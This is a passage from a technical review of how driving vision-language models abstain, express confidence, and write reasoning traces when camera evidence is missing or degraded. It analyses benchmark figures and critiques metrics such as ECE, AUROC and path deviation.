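The unsupported commitment rate is the share of questions that a model answers after losing the required evidence. The second "moving" in the table counts towards this rate even though the answer is true. The unnecessary abstention rate is the share of questions that a model declines despite having the evidence. Pair success requires both replies to be right, so a model can't score well by always answering or always declining.

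Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on the 2,830 scene-understanding questions in the test set, without first training them on DriveAnswer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct with evidence | Unnecessary abstention | Abstained without evidence | Unsupported commitment | Pair success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 6.54 | 69.47 | 30.42 | 44.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 11.77 | 49.26 | 50.74 | 17.42 |
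| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 13.18 | 44.06 | 55.94 | 13.71 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 17.39 | 41.02 | 58.98 | 14.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 6.64 | 29.33 | 70.64 | 8.62 |

Google's Gemma did best, but it still answered three in ten questions when the evidence was missing. LLaVA-OneVision answered seven in ten. These models could choose abstention as an answer, so the rates could well be higher under an ordinary driving prompt that doesn't offer that option.

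Gemma declined 2,884 of the 2,991 questions (96%) in the full test set when the images were removed and only the text and camera names were left. It declined much less often when it had clear pictures that didn't contain the answer, so a no-image test alone would have made it look more cautious than it was.

### Why pair success is so low

Pair success would be low even if the two abilities were unrelated, because a model needs both. If answering correctly with the evidence had no connection with abstaining without it, the expected rate would be the product of the two:

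Gemma: 0.6731 × 0.6947 = 46.8%, against 44.35% observed

Qwen: 0.5481 × 0.4926 = 27.0%, against 17.42% observed

The other three models also fall short of their products. The models therefore tend to abstain on questions they would have got wrong anyway and to keep answering the ones they are good at. This may be because a model with a strong language prior for a question gives the same answer with or without the frames, and the prior is often right.

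But most of the shortfall comes from differences between question types. Multiplying separately for each type and weighting by the number of questions gives 44.7% for Gemma and 18.5% for Qwen, close to what the models achieved. Within a type, then, a correct answer is little help in predicting whether the model will abstain on the other half of the pair. Qwen's overall figure is low mainly because the model answers motion questions best and almost never declines them.

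Qwen answered 83.23% of the motion questions correctly when it had several frames. When all but one moment was removed, it abstained on only 1.71%, and its pair success was 1.08%, or about 12 of the 1,109 questions. Judged on accuracy alone, motion would be Qwen's greatest strength. But an investigator who read "the pedestrian was stationary" in a log could not tell whether the model had seen several moments or one.

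The 83.23% accuracy doesn't prove that Qwen used the extra frames, either. A tester could check by comparing its single-frame and multi-frame answers. If they nearly always match, the extra frames added little, and much of the accuracy came from posture, position on the road or the language prior.

A model that can locate the relevant objects may still fail to abstain when evidence is missing. Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests, to draw boxes around the objects each question depends on. Qwen placed every required box correctly for 52.21% of the motion questions, but its pair success on them was about 1%. Across all six question types, Gemma got both the boxes and the pair right on 21.55% of questions and Qwen on 7.49%. These figures are close to what we would expect if the two successes were independent, so placing the boxes correctly barely predicts abstaining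 correctly. The other three models' box scores were so close to zero that they may have written the coordinates in a format the scorer couldn't use.

All the test questions come from 38 scenes, so luck in the choice of scenes affects the results more than a reader would expect from the number of questions. When the researchers resampled the scenes for models they had trained, the 95% ranges for pair success were about eight points wide. Gemma's gap of 2.4 points below its product could easily be due to chance.

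The recovery questions are also odd. For every model, correct answers and refusals on these questions add up to 100%, so no model chose a wrong answer. One sample question asks whether a silver sedan's identity can be recovered from another camera's view. If no other camera shows the car, "no" seems a reasonable reply, but the answer key requires the model to abstain. Only 230 of the 2,830 questions are recovery questions, so they have little effect on the totals.

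### When partial evidence is enough

DriveAnswer's rule treats partial evidence the same as none, which is open to challenge. A photograph of someone in mid-stride on a crossing doesn't record movement, but anyone would infer that the person is walking, and good driving requires such inferences.

Whether to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs k. With a probability p of being right, answering is better than declining if

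p > k / (1 + k)

If a mistake costs as much as a right answer gains, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake costs nine times as much, it needs to be more than 90% sure. DriveAnswer has no such threshold, and it counts a 95% safe inference and a wild guess as the same failure. It also accepts only a fixed answer or an abstention, so a model gets no credit for "probably walking, judging by her posture". (Whether a model's stated confidence could serve as p is a separate question.)

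This objection weakens the results but doesn't overturn them. The reviewer disputed only three of the 120 reduced image sets. Even if all three were among the 20 motion questions, 85% of the motion labels would be right, and Qwen answered 98% of the motion questions. The strict rule also suits an investigator, who wants to know what the cameras recorded, even if it would be too strict for someone driving.

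Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, give credit for answers based on partial evidence. They generated 240 indoor scenes by computer and placed furniture between the camera and a target object. Because they could also render each scene without the obstacle, they could measure how much of the object remained visible:

visible fraction = object's pixels with the obstacle / object's pixels without it

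When less than 5% of an object is visible, the right response to a question about its position, distance or size is "cannot determine". A lamp that covers 2,000 pixels, for example, falls below this threshold if only 80 of them (4%) remain visible. For partly hidden objects, human reviewers kept only the questions that people could still answer reliably, so a model that correctly infers the lamp's position from its visible half is right to answer.

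The models still had trouble, even with a prompt instructing them to choose "cannot determine" if the image lacked enough evidence. The table shows how they used that option.

| Model | Correct when answerable | Abstained when unanswerable | Share of abstentions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
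| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 62.9 | 8.3 | 54.0 |

Newer models did not consistently abstain more often. GPT-5.4 abstained on a third as many unanswerable questions as the much older GPT-4o. Yet the models did well when Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether the object was visible. As with the damaged images in DriveBench, they could often report the problem when asked about it but answered other questions as if there were no problem.

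The same thing happened with a different kind of bad evidence. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera so that the smaller of two similar objects looked larger, then asked which was really larger. GPT-5.4 went by the misleading appearance 61.1% of the time. When they asked it to pick the most informative of five views, it succeeded in 70.9% of cases. It scored only 28.5% on a combined task, in which it had to either give the right answer from the misleading view or abstain and then pick the better one. Since it gave the right answer directly in 15.6% of cases and abstained in 16.7%, it must have picked the right view after about three quarters of its abstentions. Its main weakness was failing to recognise that it needed another view. (Two of the open models, Qwen2.5-VL 32B and InternVL3 8B, can't be compared in this way, because their published combined scores are lower than their rates of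 right answers from the misleading view, which the task's definition doesn't allow.)

Results for a hidden chair in a still image of a computer-generated room may not hold for a hidden cyclist on the road. But they suggest that the failures in DriveAnswer are not due only to its strict rule or its driving questions.

### What abstention costs

A model can avoid unsupported answers by declining more questions of every kind, including ones it could answer. In the occlusion test, 22% of the questions were unanswerable because they were about things the model couldn't see. Out of 1,000 questions with the same mix, GPT-4o would correctly decline about 140 of the 220 unanswerable ones, but it would also decline about 194 of the 780 it could have answered. GPT-5-mini would needlessly decline only about 11 of those 780, but it would answer about 200 of the 220 unanswerable ones.

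Prompting a model to be cautious increases correct abstentions but reduces correct answers. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to check, before answering, whether it had enough evidence and whether the viewpoint might be misleading. It then abstained correctly on 30.4% of questions about hidden objects, up from 8.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. In 1,000 questions, that adds about 48 correct abstentions and loses about 90 correct answers, so the prompt is worthwhile only if preventing an unsupported answer is worth nearly twice as much as a correct one. Training seems to sacrifice less accuracy, since Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved on both kinds of question after Zhang and colleagues trained it on similar scenes. Training on DriveAnswer's pairs also brought unsupported commitments below 2% for Gemma and Qwen.

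The balance on a real road also depends on how often evidence is missing. DriveAnswer removes it from half of its inputs. If a vehicle's cameras instead supplied enough evidence for 950 of every 1,000 questions, Gemma, at its measured rates, would needlessly decline about 62 of the 950 and correctly decline about 35 of the other 50. It would still answer about 15 questions without the evidence. Nearly two thirds of its refusals would be unnecessary, and passengers or engineers might soon learn to ignore them. A tester should therefore report both error rates and recalculate them for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

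### A vehicle still has to act

A chatbot can decline to answer and do nothing more, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in the next second even if its model declines. Both braking hard and carrying on when one camera is unclear can cause a collision.

DriveAnswer uses fixed rules to set the reference answers for its driving-decision questions, with thresholds such as 8 metres for stopping and 20 metres for slowing. The full set of images includes frames from after the moment of decision, so these questions test judgement in hindsight. The reduced set has every camera's view of a single moment, and DriveAnswer requires the model to abstain. Gemma, Qwen, InternVL and Molmo never abstained, and LLaVA-OneVision did in 2.5% of cases.

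Those rates are not as bad as they look, because a driver with one clear glimpse of the road still has to choose something, and slowing down is often sensible. Nguyen and colleagues report these questions separately from their main results. The answers the models gave when they had the evidence are more worrying. The best of the five models scored 63.4%, while always answering "slow" would have scored 77.0%. Molmo scored 6.2%, exactly the share of questions whose answer is "proceed", so it may have recommended proceeding every time.

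For a model that advises or controls a vehicle, a tester should score the description and the action separately. The description should state what the images don't show, and the action should be safe given that gap. ObsDriveBench tests the action with questions about fallbacks, although the cautious option may be easy to spot. DriveAnswer's format doesn't allow both a statement of uncertainty and an action. If a model replied that it couldn't tell whether a pedestrian was moving and would therefore slow down, the reply would give a passenger and an investigator what they need, but DriveAnswer would count "slow" as an unsupported commitment.

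## Measuring whether confidence falls when answers get worse

A rule such as "answer only if more than 90% sure" needs a number for how sure the model is. That number has to fall when fog or glare makes the answers worse, or the rule will let bad answers through. Testers get this number in different ways but call every result "confidence".

### Tone, stated confidence and computed confidence

A passenger can judge confidence only by tone, but *Lost in Fog* (2026) found that a driving VLA made statements like "The lane ahead is clear" just as firmly with corrupted images as with clean ones.

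Stated confidence is a number that a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this number as text, so it may reflect what the model usually writes more than the evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B by changing parts of the reasoning that came before the number. In roughly two thirds of cases, the model's stated confidence in what it had seen hardly changed.

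Computed confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. If it assigned "going ahead" a probability of 0.8, its computed confidence is 80%. A tester needs access to those probabilities, which can be hard to get for driving models. According to *When and How Severely* (2026), driving VLAs don't supply calibrated uncertainty estimates, and a company that buys a VLA from another developer usually can't use the standard methods for producing those estimates.

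Stated and computed confidence can differ greatly for the same answers. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a small Qwen2-VL model to identify food in 100 photographs, with and without image damage. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition and was little help in finding wrong answers. Its computed confidence was usually much lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it failed in the darkest images, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while stated confidence fell by 3 points and computed confidence by 6.

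### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 2,000 general questions with an average confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. All the answers fell into the top confidence bin, so the ECE was the gap between average confidence and accuracy, 0.999 − 0.556 = 0.443.

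The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

An answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the average score sharply. Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

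AUROC, when used to measure error detection, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

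These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose each model answers ten questions and gets six right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.374 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would catch all its mistakes and keep all its right answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. B's AUROC would still be 1.0 if its confidence were 2% for right answers and 1% for wrong ones, and someone who took those numbers at face value would discard every answer, including the right ones.

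Real models show something close to this. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL 2B had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. Its computed confidence had a worse ECE (0.053) but a better AUROC (0.95).

Counting confident mistakes isn't enough either, because a model can avoid them by expressing uncertainty about nearly everything. *AutoTrust* (2024), an early test of driving VLMs, measured the share of all answers that were both wrong and confident. That share was about 45% for GPT-4o-mini and about 30% for most other models. It was almost zero for DriveLM-Challenge, but only because that model expressed uncertainty about nearly all its answers.

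### An uncertainty score that checks for use of the image

A model's computed confidence can be high because its language prior is strong. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a vision-aware uncertainty score that also measures how much the model's certainty depends on the image. The score uses entropy, which is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

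The software first calculates the entropy of the answer with the whole image. It then finds the image patches that the model gave the most attention while answering, hides them, and calculates the entropy again. The score is

uncertainty = H(full image) − α × [H(masked image) − H(full image)]

where H is entropy and α sets how much the image counts. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

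Suppose a model gives "turn left" a probability of 0.9 and "going ahead" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If hiding the important patches changes the probabilities to 0.5 each, the entropy rises to 0.69. With α = 2, the score is 0.33 − 2 × 0.37, or about −0.41. If hiding the patches doesn't change the probabilities, the score stays at 0.33. The model was equally sure of its original answer in both cases, but its certainty came from the image only in the first.

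Park and colleagues tested the combined score on pairs of images, one matching common knowledge and one contradicting it. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, entropy alone had an AUROC of 83.2% on the ordinary images and 48.4% on the contradictory ones. The combined score raised these to 83.6% and 70.4%.

The score can still mislead a tester. It makes a correct answer look uncertain when the answer needs little from the image, such as one about a traffic rule. It also makes an answer based on a misleading blur look well supported, because hiding the blur would make the model less sure.

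### Five models with glare, fog, blur and a blocked lens

Mammen and colleagues used this score to calculate AUROC for the models and types of image damage described earlier. Besides DriveFusionQA-4B, Alpamayo 1.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, they tested Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They calculated ECE and the Brier score from a separate confidence value but don't explain how they obtained that value. All their measures run from 0 to 100.

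On DrivingVQA, a set of French driving theory questions, no kind of damage changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points or its ECE by more than 2.6. AUROC was near the chance level of 50 even with clean images, so it had little room to fall, and it stayed between 48.7 and 57.3 for every model and condition. Mammen and colleagues point to Gemma, whose AUROC fell from 55.1 with clean images to 49.6 with motion blur. With 1,000 questions, a drop of that size is about two standard errors, and one such drop among twenty comparisons could easily occur by chance.

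Damage had a larger effect on the questions about nuScenes scenes, called NuScenes-QA-mini. The table shows the change from clean images to glare.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 47.5 → 60.0 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 51.7 → 60.1 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
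| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 27.2 → 28.5 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 29.4 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

These figures also show roughly whether confidence fell. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Gemma, that sum is 92.7% with clean images and 93.1% with glare, so the model was just as confident with glare even though it got about a fifth fewer questions right. By the same estimate, Qwen3.5's confidence rose by about 1 point and LLaVA-OneVision's by almost 4.

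Alpamayo 1.5's confidence followed its accuracy more closely. With a partly covered lens, its accuracy fell by 6.4 points and its estimated confidence by 5.1. Its confidence also fell with every kind of damage on STRIDE-QA Bench, a set of questions about distances, directions and counts. But a drop in average confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On clean NuScenes images, Alpamayo's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

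DriveFusionQA's results show why a tester needs several measures. The model was slightly more accurate with damaged images, and its ECE improved but its AUROC fell for every kind of damage. It didn't get any better at judging its own answers. Its estimated confidence stayed near 59% throughout, so the ECE improved mainly because accuracy moved a point or two closer to that figure.

The Brier score points the same way. A model that gave every answer the same confidence would score

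accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ECE²

with accuracy and ECE written as fractions. At DriveFusionQA's accuracy and ECE, this comes to 28.5 for clean images and 28.0 for glare, after multiplying by 100. The model actually scored 27.2 and 28.5. Its confidence therefore contained a little information about which answers were right when the images were clean, and apparently none under glare.

Brier scores are hard to compare between question sets. DriveFusionQA scored 18.1 on STRIDE-QA Bench, much better than its 27.2 on DrivingVQA, although it answered only 8.9% of the STRIDE questions correctly and about half of the DrivingVQA questions. A model with the same accuracy on STRIDE would score 8.9 if it gave every answer zero confidence.

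The fourth set, Open Spatial Reasoning, has only 50 questions. One answer therefore changes accuracy by 2 points, and the standard error of an AUROC is about 8 points. Mammen and colleagues treat the results from this set as supporting evidence only.

### Do models still use damaged images?

Xie and colleagues found that models often answer from general knowledge or clues in the text when images are poor. Mammen and colleagues qualify this finding, concluding that models can still make some use of damaged images. They base this partly on several models keeping an above-chance AUROC on NuScenes-QA-mini. That is weak evidence, since the score includes ordinary entropy, which can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model doesn't use the image.

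The accuracy figures support the paper's conclusion better. Qwen3.5 got 40.6% of the NuScenes questions right in fog but only 29.5% under glare. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the images, and the foggy images probably still gave the model useful information.

Mammen and colleagues limited their study to models with at most 10 billion parameters, which are more practical to run in a vehicle, so the results may not apply to larger models. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, moving from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98 for computed confidence, but only from 0.61 to 0.69 for stated confidence. Compressing the 2-billion-parameter model to save memory lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its computed confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Testers should therefore measure confidence on the compressed version that will run in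 the car.

### Confidence as fog thickens

Mammen and colleagues used synthetic damage of random severity, so their averages don't show at what point confidence starts to fall. Fauzan and Surya (2026) also used synthetic damage in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, but they increased the fog in steps measured in metres of visibility. They asked five small models to identify an object marked with a red box in 1,000 everyday photographs, choosing from four options.

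Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time with clean images, 74% with visibility of about 16 metres, and 25% at 4 metres, which is the rate expected from guessing. At 2 metres, its computed confidence still averaged 81% and its stated confidence 90%. A plain grey image gave almost the same figures, 82% and 90%. Telling the model to give a low number if the image was unclear did not lower its stated confidence at 2 metres, which was 96% with that instruction.

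The distances are approximate because Fauzan and Surya estimated depth from single photographs. Even so, their results suggest that some robustness tests use fog too thin to show whether confidence falls when accuracy does. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres, where these models lost almost no accuracy.

Giving the model an option to decline worked better than asking it for a confidence number, but the wording mattered. At 8 metres of visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of questions when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but only 53% when it read "I don't know". When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions about the same objects, the model almost never declined. In the thickest fog it answered "no" nearly every time, with a computed confidence of almost 100%.

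### Setting an alarm threshold from past mistakes

Developers can sometimes work around poor calibration by choosing a threshold from cases with known outcomes. Marques, Fang and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They drew a planned path on the front camera's image and asked a VLM whether following it would be safe. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%.

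Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to estimate danger from each model's internal state. They set the alarm threshold to catch about 90% of collisions, using other paths with known outcomes and giving more weight to scenes similar to the current one. On new scenarios, the system caught 89.6% of collisions with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos.

But the classifier also raised false alarms on 51.8% of safe paths with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos. The test had about five times as many safe paths as unsafe ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms with Qwen were correct. When Marques and colleagues replaced the classifier with the probabilities of the models' own "safe" and "unsafe" answers, the false alarm rate rose above 95%.

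The method guarantees a limit on missed collisions only if the cases used to set the threshold resemble those the car will meet. Marques and colleagues did not add damage to the images, so their results don't show how many collisions the system would miss with mud on the lens. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the experiment on damaged images, first with the threshold set on clean images and then with a new threshold set on damaged ones.

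## Testing explanations that accompany a planned path

When a driving VLA writes a reasoning trace and plans a path, a tester needs to check whether the trace reflects what the cameras recorded and whether the path follows from the trace. An investigator can rely on the trace to explain why a car braked only if both are true.

Suppose a car slows down and its trace reads "slow down for the pedestrian". If the trace depends on the cameras but doesn't affect the path, there probably was a pedestrian, but the car may have slowed for another reason. If the trace affects the path but doesn't depend on the cameras, the car slowed because of the trace, and there may have been no pedestrian. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what determined the path.

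Whether the explanation affects the path depends partly on the model's design. Tang and colleagues point out that in some VLAs, the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text. In Alpamayo, the language model writes a sentence and stores the internal numbers behind each word in a memory called the key-value cache. The path generator reads that memory, so editing the sentence can change the path, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). But the connection alone doesn't show how much the path generator uses the sentence.

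### Traces written from damaged images

In *Lost in Fog*, published in May 2026, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested Alpamayo R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They ran each clip with clean images and then with each of eight kinds of image damage, applied to all cameras at once, but left the ego history intact. Path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the 64 points of the path. The table shows six of the eight conditions.

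| Damage | Mean path error (m) | Traces that changed | Paths that moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – | – |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightening | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkening | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Heaviest noise | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Path error increased most in clips that involved following another vehicle (by up to 0.34 metres) or obeying a stop signal (by up to 0.36 metres).

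The changed traces show that Alpamayo R1's text depends at least partly on its images, since only the images differed between runs. The 47.3% of traces that did not change under the heaviest noise are hard to interpret without a run with black frames.

In one clip with heavy noise, the model lost track of the vehicle in front. On the clean images, its trace was "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead." With noise, the trace became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The second trace gives no hint that the images were bad, which fits the paper's finding that traces are worded just as confidently on damaged images, though the paper gives no count. An engineer reading the log would see a complete, confidently worded reason for not slowing down.

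### How far the paths moved

The paper's main result is that the path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the trace changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. This sounds as if the car would end up on the far side of the street, but the measure is not an ordinary distance. It combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where d₁ is the distance between the clean and damaged paths at the first point, and so on. If every point moves by the same distance d, the deviation is 8d. A deviation of 5 metres is then about 0.6 metres per point, 4.1 metres is about 0.5, and 21.8 metres is about 2.7.

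The published deviation can't be an average distance per point. Its mean over all 15,968 damaged runs was about 10.2 metres. But the clean paths were on average 2.0 metres from the recorded path and the damaged ones 2.1 metres, so clean and damaged paths can be at most 4.1 metres apart on average.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a 5-metre deviation as enough for "multi-lane departure at highway speeds". But if the gap between the two paths grows steadily, a 5-metre deviation means they end about 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds, less than a third of the width of a typical lane. The gap may also lie along the road instead of across it, in which case the car stays in its lane and arrives a fraction of a second earlier or later.

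Some of the changes were large. *When and How Severely*, by the same researchers, sorted the 5,443 cases with changed traces into six bands by deviation. About 5% fell into the top two bands, where deviations averaged 76 and 124 metres, or about 9.5 and 15.5 metres per point. The share was 11.8% for clips with stop signals and 2.9% for simple lane keeping. This difference makes sense because stopping and driving on lead to very different paths.

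Deviation measures the distance from the path the model plans from clean input, not from a safe path, so a large deviation isn't necessarily an error. The heaviest noise moved 70.6% of paths by more than 5 metres but raised the mean path error by only 0.30 metres.

### Whether a changed trace means a changed decision

Heavier damage changes more traces and moves more paths, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing clips with the same kind of damage removes much of this effect, and paths still deviate more when the trace changes. With light fog, the deviation was 13.5 times larger when the trace changed than when it didn't, and with the heaviest noise it was 2.7 times larger. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the text moved the path.

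Chance may account for part of the change in the path. Alpamayo picks its words partly at random and builds its path from a random starting point. The researchers reset the random number generator before every run, but if the words and the path draw on the same sequence of random numbers, a trace with one extra word uses more of that sequence. The path then starts from a different point and may change even if the meaning of the trace hasn't. Running the clean images several times with different random numbers would show how much the path varies by chance alone.

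A result in the follow-up paper would fit this explanation. Among the changed traces, the amount of changed text had almost no correlation with the path's deviation (−0.03). Paths moved as far with light edits as with complete rewrites.

The two papers also disagree about what changed in the traces. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9% of the changed traces had a different action word or referred to a different object, and that mere rewording was negligible. *When and How Severely* reports that 71% of the changed traces kept the same type of action, which it describes as surface rewrites. Both figures can be right if many traces kept the action but named the object differently. Either way, a changed trace often doesn't mean a changed decision. The method counts a single different word as a change, so it can't distinguish the lost lead vehicle from a harmless synonym.

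### A changed trace as a warning

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using a changed trace as an alarm. They treat a deviation of more than 5 metres as unsafe and counted how often a changed trace coincided with one. With the mildest noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the unsafe cases and went off in 4.1% of the others. With the heaviest noise, those figures were 63.3% and 27.1%.

For the heaviest noise, those rates mean that about 1,409 of the 1,996 paths moved by more than 5 metres. The alarm caught 892 of them, missed 517, and raised about 159 false alarms. Around 85% of all alarms were right, but an alarm that went off at random would have been right 70.6% of the time, because that many paths had moved. The alarm is much more informative with mild noise, where about 82% of alarms were right even though only 18.8% of paths had moved.

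A vehicle couldn't use this alarm as tested. To know that a trace has changed, the software needs the trace that the model would have written from clean images of the same moment, and a car in fog has no such images. Comparing each trace with the one before it is a possible substitute, but traces should also change when the road does. (Other runtime monitors, and filters that clean up the images, belong with the remedies.)

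### Traces written from clear images

Traces can be wrong about the scene even when no damage has been added to the images. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 traces that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators compared each trace with the camera footage, without looking at the path, and rejected 50 of them. Of those 50, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support. For example, one trace placed a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

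Traces about lane keeping were acceptable in 61 of 75 cases, but traces about lane changes were acceptable in only 16 of 42. The sample was chosen to favour variety, so the overall failure rate of about one in three is not an estimate for ordinary driving. One person did most of the labelling, although a second person independently checked ten traces and agreed on nine.

A trace can be wrong and still depend on the images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by erasing the object given as the reason in a trace. If the trace mentioned a stopped truck, for example, they removed the truck and its shadow from every frame, filled in the background, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo R1 and 104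 with AutoVLA. The new traces no longer described the missing object as present.

This is the best evidence so far that driving VLAs detect the objects they name, at least when the images are clear. Anyone repeating the experiment should also erase something irrelevant, such as a parked car on a side street, to check that the trace stays the same.

Not every model does well even with clear images. In *VLADriveBench*, Uber researchers Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs in the driving simulator CARLA. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of the traces from ORION, an open VLA, described something that wasn't there, depending on how far away the pedestrian was. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 17% to 19%. When ORION mentioned a red light less than 10 metres away, it got the colour wrong nearly half the time. Unfamiliar images can't explain these errors, since ORION's training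 data came from the same simulator.

### When the trace and the path agree

A tester might check whether a path follows from its trace by measuring how often the two match. Nguyen and colleagues compared the speed change in each trace (accelerate, maintain or slow down) with the one in the planned path. ORION's traces matched in 74% to 100% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's traces matched far less often near hazards, and in only 13% of cases when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead. ORION seems far more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5.

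Replacing the traces gave the opposite result. When Nguyen and colleagues gave ORION text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light on an empty road, it drove faster, averaging about 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. One of ORION's own traces made it brake, and it braked just as much when the words of that trace were shuffled. Filling the trace with 450 repetitions of the word "depicts" slowed it to 3.5 metres per second. So the text affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning. ORION's traces and paths match because both respond to the same images.

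Alpamayo 1.5's poor match was largely due to timing. The car braked early and was already crawling while the instruction in the trace was still to slow down.

A test of faithfulness therefore has to change the meaning of a trace and compare the result with two controls. Putting the model's own trace back in should change nothing, which shows that the procedure itself is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues did this and found no meaningful difference in any model's planned path. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning shows how much the path reacts to wording alone. Manalu and colleagues subtract that reaction for each scene:

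effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after rewording

The table gives the effects of several edits applied to four VLAs, in metres, averaged over all points of the path. The last column shows how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked, without any subtraction.

| Model | Trace deleted | Trace replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
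|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

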